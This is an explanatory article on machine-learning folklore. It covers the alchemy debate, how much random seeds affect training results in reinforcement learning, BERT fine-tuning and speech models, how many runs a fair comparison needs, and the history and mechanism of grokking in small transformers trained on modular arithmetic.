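# Folklore in machine learning: how informal claims come to be accepted, formalized or refuted

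## What is folklore in machine learning, and how does it spread?

Folklore in machine learning consists of claims that practitioners widely believe but that have no agreed source and that nobody has tested systematically. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples, and most of its folklore concerns neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators. Much of this folklore is practical advice. A newcomer who asks how large the steps of a training run should be may hear "start at 0.001, and divide by ten if it blows up". This is common and often good advice, but few of the people who give it could name an experiment that covers the newcomer's own network.

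In 2018, François Chollet, then at Google, told the journal *Science* that researchers rely on "folklore and magic spells". In the extracts that MindBlog (2018) reprints, his example is also the step size, which he says people set using pet methods without understanding why one works better than another.

### The vocabulary of training

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A small network has thousands of weights, and a large language model has hundreds of billions. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. Training adjusts them using examples, called the training data, and a single number, the training loss, which measures how far the network's answers on those examples are from the right ones.

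The usual way of adjusting the weights is gradient descent. For each weight the computer works out the slope of the loss, that is, whether a small increase in the weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves every weight a little way downhill and starts again:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

A weight of 0.50, with a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, becomes 0.48 after one step. If the learning rate is too high, the steps overshoot and the loss rises sharply, and if it is too low, training is very slow. The computer estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples, because going through all the data at every step would take too much computation. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each step, so a weight stays large only if updates from the data keep increasing it.

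A network overfits when it memorizes its training examples, quirks included, so that it reaches a very low training loss but does badly on new data. To detect overfitting, researchers hold back some test data and measure the finished network on them. Good performance on data outside the training set is called generalization. Textbooks recommend also holding back validation data for comparing versions of the network during development, so that the test data stay unused until the end.

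Chance also affects training, through the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the random seed fixes both. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights and sometimes noticeably different results.

### Folk theorems

Mathematicians had folklore long before machine learning did. According to nLab's *folklore*, an entry in a wiki for research mathematics, a theorem is folklore when the community has long accepted it but nobody has published a proof in the usual way. The entry's test is that a reference for a well-known result must be easy to give, so a result that only feels well known is folklore if no reference turns up.

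In the 1980 paper *On Folk Theorems*, the computer scientist David Harel proposed popularity, anonymous authorship and apparent age as the criteria for a folk theorem. Harel's worked example was the result that any program, however tangled its jumps, can be rewritten with only one loop. Writers habitually credited this to a 1966 paper by Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini, which, Harel remarked, people apparently cited more often than they read in detail. Harel went through a large number of papers and concluded that most of them had misdescribed what Böhm and Jacopini proved, and that the single-loop result goes back to John von Neumann and Stephen Kleene, at the beginnings of computing theory.

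A folk theorem can be safe to use even if its origin is unclear, because anyone can check the proof. The proof in Harel's example takes a few lines and works for every program. Each block of the program gets a number, and a variable holds the number of the next block. A single loop looks up the variable, runs the block with that number, and stores the number of the block that should follow.

There is no such proof behind "Start at 0.001". Whether it is right depends on the network's design and size, the data, the number of steps, the exact variant of gradient descent and many other factors. The people who first found that it worked may have recorded very little of this, and hardly anyone would think to record some of the conditions. Ben Recht and Ali Rahimi, in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), point to two bug reports for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, in which adding numbers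 in a different order led gradient descent to a quite different solution.

For this reason a claim about neural networks should specify the models, data, sizes and settings for which someone has shown it to hold. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (Chang and Lipson, 2019) challenges the conventional wisdom that more data means a better network, using an experiment by Toneva and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Toneva's team identified the training images that a network never got wrong after first classifying them correctly. Removing 30% of the collection, chosen from those images, left test accuracy almost unchanged, whereas removing 30% at random lowered it by about a percentage point. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories, they could remove only 8%. Repeating the CIFAR-10 result as "a third of the data is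 redundant", without naming the dataset, would therefore create new folklore.

Mathematical folklore sometimes also does harm. According to the nLab entry, folklore convictions, both correct and incorrect, have seriously impeded progress in semi-formal fields such as theoretical physics. The entry also quotes a satirical definition by the category theorist Paul Taylor, in which someone once sketched the proof on an envelope for three people in Chicago in 1973, and any younger person who now tries to publish a proper proof "will get shot down in flames".

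### Observation, explanation, prescription

A folklore claim can be an observation that something happens, an explanation of why it happens, or a prescription for what to do as a result. Practitioners often don't distinguish between these, so they treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

A good example is the belief that researchers have made their test sets unreliable by reusing them. The textbook rule is that nobody should look at the test data until the end. But papers with poor test results seldom get written, let alone published, so the field picks its methods by their test scores. Chang and Lipson call this using the test set for validation, and they look at its effect on CIFAR-10. In 2018, Recht and colleagues had built a new test set for it, drawing new photographs from the same repository and following the original procedure as closely as they could. All 30 existing models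 they ran on it did worse than on the original test set, by between 4 and 15 percentage points.

The belief is therefore right as an observation, because the published scores were too high as a guide to accuracy on new photographs. The figures do not fit well with the natural explanation, which Chang and Lipson accept, that the field had overfitted to the old test set. If researchers had been tuning their designs to the peculiarities of the old test images, the gains should have been smaller on the new set, but they were larger. Between AlexNet, an early network, and the best model in the comparison, accuracy rose by 15 points on the old images (from 82.0% to 97.1%) and by 24 points on the new ones (from 68.9% to 93.0%). Recht and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2019 on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and attributed the drop mainly to the new images being slightly harder.

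The advice not to quote an old test score as the accuracy to expect in use still holds. But it would have been poor advice on CIFAR-10 to avoid using the old test set to choose between models, since the models kept roughly the same ranking on the old and new test sets.

### How claims travel

Conversation is the oldest way folklore spreads, and it leaves the fewest records. Programmers seem to have told one another for several years to avoid the "go to" instruction, which makes a program jump to another line, before Edsger Dijkstra published the advice in 1968. Teaching spreads folklore in a similar way. In a lecture for MIT's deep learning course in autumn 2024, Phillip Isola offered "practical advice and heuristics and hacks" and warned the class that these were anecdotes from personal experience, with which not everybody would agree. A student who later repeats the advice in another laboratory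 may leave out the warning.

Blogs and personal notes contain much of what papers leave out. Chang and Lipson's list of myths began as a blog post. Some researchers publish their lab notes, as in *An Alchemist's Notes on Deep Learning*, a site last updated in November 2025. Its notes include code that readers can run, which makes them easier to check than many formal papers. In *Understanding focused deep learning research*, a set of slides from 2026, Pinson describes reviewers who are either mathematicians or interested only in practical applications, and suggests splitting a finding between a formal paper and a blog post or recorded talk, so that the intuition appears where no reviewer sees it. Forums and bug trackers record failures that papers leave out. The TensorFlow reports that Recht and Rahimi cited, for example, were complaints from users whose training had gone wrong.

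Default settings in code are the least visible way folklore spreads, because nobody has to say anything. A software library needs a value for every setting, so its programmers choose values that worked on their own problems. A user who keeps a default makes no decision and records no reason, and the next team copies the user's code. By then, using the value amounts to assuming that it suits the new problem too, though no one has asserted this or feels obliged to defend it.

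An accident described in *An Addendum to Alchemy* shows how much can hang on one of these numbers. Adam is a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts the step for each weight to the recent size of its slopes. For this it keeps a running average of the squared slope:

new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × slope²

With the default of 0.999, the average mostly reflects about the last thousand steps. In one case from Recht and Rahimi's talk, a change in how the software rounded numbers turned 0.999 into 1. The second term then vanished, the average stayed at its starting value of zero, and Adam divided by zero. Recht and Rahimi had presented the case as a sign that gradient descent is fragile. After a colleague traced the cause, they reclassified it as a software bug, less damning than they had thought.

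They also describe a subtler effect that makes a default hard to dislodge even when people test it. Practitioners adjust the design of a network until gradient descent or Adam can train it, and drop the designs that fail, so the surviving designs suit the usual method. Somebody who then tries a faster method on them may well get worse test results and conclude that the default was best all along, even though part of this evidence comes from having selected designs that suit the default.

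### The alchemy dispute

All this became a public quarrel in December 2017. Rahimi and Recht had won the "test of time" award at NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS), the field's leading conference, for a ten-year-old paper on random features, a fast method with solid theory behind it. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy.

Rahimi meant the comparison to alchemy as less of an insult than it sounded. In passages quoted in Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, he credits alchemists with metallurgy, dyes and glass-making, but adds that they also believed in leeches and in turning base metal into gold. On this view, the trouble with alchemy is that its practitioners could not tell good recipes from bad ones. "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine," Rahimi wrote, but he argued that the field was now building systems that govern health care and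 public debate, and that these should rest on verifiable knowledge.

Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern neural networks and then head of AI research at Facebook, answered within days. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the charge insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that working devices nearly always come before their theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. This happens, he said, because theorists left to themselves study simple things and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

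LeCun's strongest argument was historical. Neural networks once lacked any guarantee that training would converge. Although they worked well in many situations, the machine-learning community dropped them for more than ten years in favour of methods it could prove things about. LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under the street light when you know they are somewhere else. Recht's own later measurements support the point about performance. In the 2018 CIFAR-10 comparison, models built on random features, the prize-winning method, scored between 83% and 86% on the original test set, while the best neural networks scored 97%.

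In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that the problem was one of pedagogy. People like LeCun had built their intuitions over more experiments than almost anyone else had run, and their results looked like magic to newcomers because experts talked about whole models and never about small building blocks. Rahimi wanted "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would let others catch up, but had not asked for proofs first, and granted that alchemical approaches speed everyone up. In their addendum, Rahimi and Recht wrote more bluntly that the most important part of rigor is "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories", by which they meant controlled experiments like a physicist's. They thought "because it worked" should be the justification of last resort.

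Read this way, the two sides disagree about less than their tone suggests. LeCun's history is a strong argument against rejecting a method because it lacks a theory, but it doesn't show that people know which parts of a successful method make it work. Rahimi and colleagues offered evidence on that point in a 2018 paper following up the speech. According to Live Science, the paper showed that many algorithms contain added features that are essentially useless, and that many work better without them. The remedies they proposed take little effort: deleting the parts one at a time to see what changes, and running basic sanity tests on the results. LeCun told *Science* that "it's not alchemy, it's engineering", and his remaining worry was that time spent on understanding is taken away from inventing.

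Others took up the word. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post by a theorist who also teaches cryptography, compared machine learning to cryptography before Claude Shannon and before Diffie and Hellman, when it too was a collection of tricks. The talks at the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* (2019) meeting, held in Princeton in February and subtitled "Alchemy or Science?", began with an introduction to the controversy. Zachary Lipton then listed complaints about the field's papers, including "a blurring of fact and fancy" and experiments that could not prove anything false.

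By 2024, "alchemy" had become much less of an insult. That December, Zico Kolter (2024) gave a keynote at a NeurIPS workshop titled *Is this really science?*, which its subtitle calls "a lukewarm defense of alchemy". The workshop existed to promote more or less what Rahimi had asked for. In *Scientific Methods for Understanding Neural Networks*, the workshop's organizers, Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues, observed that theorems about deep learning had so far covered only oversimplified settings, and called for controlled experiments that could confirm or refute existing assumptions.

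Kolter's own research at Carnegie Mellon University supports such a defence. In 2018 and 2019 Kolter and coauthors published methods that provably protect an image classifier against small malicious changes to a picture. The guarantees were real, but the protected models were considerably less accurate, and industry mostly preferred the better-performing models. Kolter's group also ran experiments that didn't aim to prove a theorem. One compared pairs of networks with the same design but different starting weights, and found that the share of new inputs on which the two disagree roughly equals their average error. That gives an estimate of test error without any labelled test examples. A defender of alchemy can say that any later theory will have to explain such regularities. The defence stays lukewarm because it covers only people who run the comparison and report its conditions, so it does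 little to justify someone's favourite learning rate.

LeCun had told Rahimi to work on the theory, and many people have. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) gathers five lines of research into what it calls "learning mechanics", a physics of training whose calculations should closely predict experimental results. *Quick paper review* reviews the paper sympathetically on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. It says the main concrete application so far is perhaps new rules of thumb for choosing learning rates and starting weights as networks and datasets grow.

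## How much does the random seed matter, and how was that established?

Practitioners complained about lucky seeds well before anyone measured seed sensitivity, which is how much results vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Measurements made since 2017 show that the effect ranges widely. A new seed changes a typical image classifier's score by a few tenths of a percentage point, but it can also turn a useful language model into one that does no better than guessing. A finished model may also answer the same question differently on two occasions, but that has other causes.

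### Ten runs of one algorithm

The complaints were strongest in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Chance has a larger effect there because the program's early random moves affect the experience it later learns from. According to *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), several well-known codebases included a routine that searched for the best seed.

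In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used an algorithm called TRPO to train a simulated cheetah to run. They did this ten times with identical settings, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves looked as though they came from different algorithms, and the difference between them was statistically significant on a standard test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016).

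Averaging five runs was respectable at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), none of the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson's team reviewed used more than five seeds, and some averaged only their best runs.

All ten runs came from the same algorithm, so a sound test on a random split should give a p-value this low only about once in 600 tries. Either this split was unusually lopsided (there are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five) or the test gave too low a p-value. The experiment shows that comparing two five-run averages can mislead badly, but not how often.

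### Fine-tuning BERT 2,100 times

The next large measurement involved BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT first learned general English from a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Users then fine-tune it, training it a little further on a small labelled dataset for their own task. The larger version of BERT had a reputation for failing during fine-tuning for no visible reason, and its creators dealt with this by restarting several times and keeping the best result.

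Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned this model 2,100 times on four tasks. They used separate seeds for the two sources of randomness, the order of the training data and the starting weights of a small added layer, which held 0.0006% of the model's weights. On each of three tasks, they ran all 625 combinations of 25 data-order seeds and 25 starting-weight seeds. On the largest task, they did 225 runs.

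The results depended heavily on the task. In RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. RTE has only 2,500 training examples, and its scores had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points. Many runs did no better than always giving the most common answer. In SST, the model judges whether a film review is positive. SST has 67,000 training examples, and the standard deviation was under 0.3 points.

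The best of the 625 runs on RTE scored 77.3%, compared with about 70% in earlier papers for the same model and procedure. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the best run scored 91.4, higher than the published scores of three newer models (XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT), so a reader of the leaderboard would have thought it came from a better method.

Dodge and colleagues also asked whether some seeds are consistently better than others. One set of starting weights came first on two tasks, second on another and third on the fourth, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Their tests within each task, which compared the best seed with the worst, are weaker evidence because they chose the pair after seeing the scores. Among 25 seeds there are 300 pairs, and the most extreme pair will usually look different by chance. If we multiply each p-value by 300, a crude but common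 correction, only two of the eight stay below 0.05. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns of the same problem in reinforcement learning, where researchers who choose among seeds may be making multiple comparisons without realizing it.

### Why BERT was unstable

In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested and rejected the two explanations researchers had for the failed runs. The more common one was that the datasets were too small. The other was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one.

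To test whether small datasets cause the failures, they cut three larger datasets to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuned BERT with 25 seeds on each. With the usual three passes through the data, many more runs failed, as the explanation predicts. But three passes through a smaller dataset also means fewer training steps. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as on the full data, only one run failed across the three datasets. These models were less accurate than those trained on the full data, as expected, but about as stable.

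The failed models had become worse at BERT's original task of filling in missing words, and Mosbach and colleagues could often reverse this forgetting by restoring about 10 of the 24 layers to their pretrained values. But the training loss of the failed runs had stayed near 0.69, the loss from giving two possible answers equal probability. Because these runs never learned the new task, learning it can't have caused the forgetting, which was instead a symptom of the failed training.

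Part of the real cause was a missing line in the recipe. The recipe used Adam, which divides each step by the square root of its running average of squared slopes. That average starts at zero, so at first it is much too small and the steps come out too large. Adam's designers had therefore included a correction:

corrected learning rate = learning rate × √(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

Here t is the step number. The factor multiplying the learning rate is 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. BERT's original recipe left out the correction, so its tenth step was more than six times as large as Adam's designers intended. The recipe did raise the learning rate gradually from zero, but only over the first tenth of training.

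The arithmetic also explains why small datasets seemed to be the cause. With batches of 16 and three passes over the data, a run on RTE lasts about 470 steps, all within the period when the missing correction matters, while a run on SST lasts over 12,000.

In the failed runs, the gradients in the lower layers shrank almost to zero, so those layers stopped learning. Restoring the correction made training much more stable, as did training longer at a lower learning rate. With their full recipe, Mosbach and colleagues got similar scores across 25 seeds on each of three tasks. Another team reached a similar conclusion about the correction at about the same time. The finding covers only the large version of BERT and two related models, one of which, RoBERTa, benefited less. The smaller BERT had never been unstable.

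BERT's results did therefore depend on the seed, but the explanations for this were wrong. Users who had been restarting training until they got a good run could correct the training recipe instead. Some seed sensitivity remained even then, since runs with almost equal training loss still differed noticeably on held-out data.

### How much of the spread is real?

Two test scores can differ because of the random seed alone. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) looked for "black swans", seeds with radically different results, by training a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Average accuracy was 90.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst seed scored 89.0% and the best 90.8%, a gap that many papers would present as progress. But 10,000 draws from a normal distribution would be expected to span nearly eight standard deviations, or 1.8 points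 here, so the extremes are about what a search of that size should produce.

Keller Jordan went further in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2024), arguing that most of this spread does not reflect differences in quality. A trained network classifies most test images reliably, but its chance of getting a minority of them right is close to even. A lucky seed happened to get more of those uncertain images right among these particular 10,000, and it would not keep that advantage on new images from the same source. Jordan tested this by splitting the test set in half. After sufficiently long training, the runs that did well on one half did hardly any better than the others on the second half.

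The size of this effect can be worked out. Suppose a share p of runs gets a certain image right. Two runs then differ on that image, one right and one wrong, with probability 2p(1 − p). By the regularity that Kolter's group found, this disagreement roughly equals the error rate, so in a task with two categories the average of p(1 − p) is about half the error rate. If runs also make their mistakes independently from one image to the next, as Jordan found they nearly do, then

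standard deviation between runs ≈ √(error rate / (2 × number of test examples))

With a 10% error rate and 10,000 test images, the formula gives a spread of 0.22 points. It slightly overstates the spread for ten categories, as in CIFAR-10, but the result is close enough to Picard's 0.23 to suggest that luck with the test set explains most of the spread in that scan.

Jordan's argument can account for the spread in BERT's results on SST, the stable task, but not on RTE, where the failures were real. RTE's held-out set has 277 examples, so at a 30% error rate the formula allows a spread of about 2.3 points, a third of what Dodge and colleagues measured. On SST it allows about 0.6 points, which is more than the observed spread.

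Jordan's conclusion is about fresh data from the same source, but a model in use often receives different kinds of data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in seed. The standard deviation of the copies' scores was about 0.1 points on the ordinary ImageNet test set, but more than 2 points on pixelated versions of the images. The researchers call this underspecification, meaning that many different solutions satisfy the training data and the test set equally well, and chance determines which one a run arrives at.

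The same pattern was starker in a speech-recognition experiment. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech model with six different seeds, using 460 hours of audiobook recordings. The six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another on held-out audiobook recordings, but up to 8.57 points apart on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. The seed that did best on the audiobooks did worst on Common Voice, so the usual check on held-out data would have selected the worst of the six models for those recordings.

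Ginjala and colleagues also ruled out the choice of test recordings as the cause of the spread between seeds for one of their results, the ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served accents. Their original accent data included only 51 recordings for one group. When they built a larger set with 1,500 per group, the uncertainty due to the choice of recordings shrank ninefold, but the spread between seeds hardly changed (from 1.27 to 1.22) because it came from differences between the models.

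### What newer models show

The random seed seems to make fairly little difference when pretraining language models from scratch, at least for small models. In 2025, Oskar van der Wal and colleagues released PolyPythias, 45 new training runs of the open Pythia models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Training followed much the same course whatever the seed, except in a few outlying runs.

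*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) used nine of these runs to check for an odd phase early in the training of Pythia models. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and ends "John gave a drink to", the next word should be Mary. During this phase, the models prefer John, the name they have already seen twice, even though their predictions of text in general are improving. The phase appeared in all nine runs. On average, accuracy fell to 27.7% at the lowest point, compared with 50% for guessing.

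*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger pretraining experiment. The experiment tested a method that trains a model briefly on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before any real text. In a model with 3 billion weights, the method raised the average score on ten benchmarks with all three seeds, by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Earlier researchers had explained the method's success by saying that brackets teach a model something about grammar, but the change on a grammar test differed in sign between seeds, at −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9.

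For the check, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the setting where the method had shown its largest gain at that size, a choice that favoured the method. A single run at the same size on another mixture of training text had shown no gain.

Fine-tuning can still be much less stable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained existing models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks comparing datasets and recipes, and built five new datasets to raise a disappointing score. Then they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. They gave up five conclusions they had already written down. One concerned a carefully selected set of 15,607 training examples. Training on it gave a score of 69.5, against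 69.0 for the same number of examples picked at random.

Formatting errors may partly explain the low score. In that run, the model failed to put its answer on the requested final line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread precisely. The estimated standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7. Other measurements barely differed between runs. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was between 132 and 152 words long. How much the seed matters therefore depends on what is measured as well as on the model.

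More training data sometimes reduces the seed's effect relative to that of a design choice. Ginjala and colleagues compared the effect of the seed with that of how strongly the system compresses its audio input. They used 30 combinations of demographic category and fairness measure, all based on differences in error rates between groups of speakers. The seed produced more spread than compression on 23 of the 30 after training on 460 hours of audio, but on only 6 after 960 hours.

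The variety of the recordings may explain this, since the first 460 hours were all clean speech and the final 500 hours added more varied recordings. A separate test of this explanation was inconclusive. Quantity alone doesn't explain the result, because the spread between seeds grew by more than a third between 100 and 460 hours.

### A seed that missed the data order

Changing the seed does not always change everything random in training, though all these studies assume it does. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, Liu and Wu (2026) used seeds 1, 2 and 3 to train a model that answers questions about images, and reported means with standard deviations. In their code, the seed controlled the starting weights and dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. But the seed was not passed to the code that shuffled the data, so all three runs went through the 665,000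 training examples in the same order.

Liu and Wu disclosed this in an appendix, described their figures as a lower bound, and gave a one-line fix. They expected the true spread to be only modestly wider. The BERT experiments give some support for that expectation. When Dodge and colleagues fixed either seed and varied the other, they still saw almost the full spread (6.6 or 6.7 of the 6.9 points on RTE).

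In the speech experiment, however, every run began from identical weights, and switching off dropout still left 78% of the spread on the main fairness measure. Data order is the most likely remaining cause, though small differences in how the hardware adds numbers could also contribute. In a system like that, fixing the data order might hide most of the seed's effect. When a paper reports "three seeds", readers can't tell which sources of randomness varied unless the paper lists what the seed controlled.

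### How many runs are enough?

Let σ be the standard deviation between runs of one method. The average of n runs has a standard error of σ/√n, so averaging four runs halves the standard error of a single run, and halving it again takes sixteen runs. If two methods have the same σ and n runs each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), because both averages are uncertain.

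A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between equally good methods. To pass it, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. A true difference of exactly that size would pass only half the time, because the observed value falls below the true one as often as above it. For an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting Δ equal to 2.8 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

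n = 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)²

If the methods differ by one standard deviation, the experiment needs 16 runs of each method. A difference half as large needs 63 of each. With five runs of each, which was once customary in reinforcement learning, the chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation is less than one in three.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this calculation with a stricter requirement of 90% power. They would have needed about 11 runs per method to confirm an effect of 6.3 points and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points, and they didn't have the resources for either.

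Reporting only the best run creates a bias that grows with the number of attempts:

| Runs of each method | Standard error of the average | Difference needed for 80% power | Average gain from reporting the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58σ | 2.3σ | 0.8σ |
| 5 | 0.45σ | 1.8σ | 1.2σ |
| 10 | 0.32σ | 1.3σ | 1.5σ |
| 16 | 0.25σ | 1.0σ | 1.8σ |

A researcher who trains a method ten times and publishes the best score will on average appear to beat an equally good rival, trained once, by 1.5 standard deviations. In Picard's scan that would be about 0.35 points. Choosing the best of ten models for use is sensible, but comparing its score with a rival's is misleading if the rival was not also trained ten times, or if the score comes from the same data used to choose the model.

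In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) recommends tuning the seed like any other setting. Bethard reviewed 85 papers on language processing and found risky uses of seeds in more than half. Some papers fixed a single seed and called the result replicable. Others compared methods by varying only the seed, which is close to what many reformers advise. This is risky partly because the learning rate and all other settings stay fixed, perhaps at values that favour one method.

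For three or five runs, the differences needed are somewhat larger than the table shows, because the researcher has to estimate σ from the same few runs. The table also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and often they don't. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports on 250 runs at each of many settings, and many of the score distributions are lopsided or have two peaks. In one case most runs did well and a long tail did badly. Someone who tried three seeds would probably get three good runs and report their average without learning that the method sometimes fails.

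### When a run costs too much to repeat

The 3-billion-weight experiments of Yamaguchi and colleagues alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so repeating all of them was not feasible. They repeated only the configuration their conclusions relied on most. Elsewhere they checked whether results agreed across 12 combinations of model size and training text, and averaged each score over the second half of training instead of relying on the final model. On the grammar test, averaging reversed the direction of the effect in half of the 12 cases. But averaging only smooths out fluctuations within a run. Every snapshot from one run shares the same starting weights and data order, so the average gives little evidence of how results would differ with another seed.

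Another option is to pool models trained with different recipes. Kirouane and Petrocheilos grouped 15 separately trained models by whether their training included a certain second phase. The groups differed by 6.9 points, less than the gap between the best and worst seeds, but this was the only accuracy effect that remained statistically significant (p = 0.0008), because it was based on many runs. They advise measuring the seed's effect before comparing recipes.

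Researchers can also estimate the spread on a smaller model and assume that it carries over, as Liu and Wu did when they had the resources for only single runs of their larger one. That assumption is risky. In the speech experiment, the number of seeds needed to detect a given difference on one fairness measure fell from five to one when the training data increased from 460 to 960 hours. Stopping unpromising runs early, which Dodge and colleagues recommend, reduces the compute needed to find a good model but doesn't show how a typical run would turn out.

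If each method is run only once and the estimate of σ is taken from elsewhere, the two scores must differ by about 2.8σ to exceed the gap that the seed alone would normally produce. In the Greek experiment, that would be about 12 points.

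## How did grokking go from an accident to a theory, and does it matter in practice?

Researchers usually stop training a network once it has fitted its training data and its results on held-out data no longer improve. In some small experiments, stopping then would be far too early. The network fits the training data perfectly, does badly on unseen data for thousands more steps, and then reaches nearly 100% accuracy on it. Researchers call this grokking, a word Robert Heinlein coined in a novel for understanding something completely. Grokking is easy to reproduce, but people still disagree about what causes it and whether it is a reason to keep training, as some conclude.

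### Two versions of an accident

A team at OpenAI discovered grokking by accident, but published accounts differ on what the accident was. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the person training the network went on vacation and forgot to stop the run. The article quotes the team's leader, Alethea Power, as saying that they got lucky, "and by lucky, I mean forgetful", in a September 2022 talk.

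According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to know how many sums a model must see before it can add any two numbers, and they accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours. This version of the story doesn't mention a vacation.

Both versions may be true, since a vacation would account for the days. But neither gives a date or identifies the run, and the team's own paper doesn't mention an accident. Communications of the ACM's *Training Neural Networks to Grok* retells the story without the vacation or the names, and *Do machine learning models memorize or generalize?*, a Google Research article, places the discovery in 2021. The origin of grokking has itself become folklore, and the forgetful researcher in the Quanta version is unnamed, like the author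 of a folk theorem. This uncertainty matters little because the experiment runs on a single graphics card and other groups have repeated it.

### A table with half its entries missing

In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers start again from 0 after 96, as hours do after 12, so 90 + 10 = 3. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to complete tables of such operations. Each number was a separate, meaningless symbol, so the networks could learn that 5 comes before 6 only from the equations.

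Their best-known example is division, where a/b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b. The full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations. They trained a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 weights on a random half of the equations and tested it on the other half. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, use a step called attention to combine information from different positions in the input.

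The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. On the half held out from training, it showed very little sign of generalization until about step 100,000 and came close to full accuracy only after almost a million. Unlike the accidental run, this one was designed to show how late generalization can begin, so the team raised its usual limit of 100,000 steps and switched off weight decay.

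The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. In another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the team trained networks on between 25% and 30% of the table. Each percentage point less data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%, so training on 25% took five to eight times as long as training on 30%. With much larger shares of the table, accuracy on training and held-out equations rose more or less together. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other settings. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalized within the step limit, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

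### Addition on a circle

Power's team noticed that some of their trained networks represented numbers as points lying roughly on a circle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out why in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and strong weight decay. It fitted these pairs early and generalized after about 10,000 steps. They then reconstructed its calculation from the weights.

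The first layer turns each number a into two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), which mark a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number that fixes the order of the points. With k = 1 the numbers follow one another as on a clock, and with k = 14 each number lies 14 places on from the one before. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles, and a standard identity does this by multiplying coordinates:

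cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A matching identity gives the sine. Attention and the layer after it carry out these multiplications. For each candidate answer c, the final layer then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

A single circle leaves almost no margin for error, because the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. This network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, since an answer that is nearly right on some circles is far off on others.

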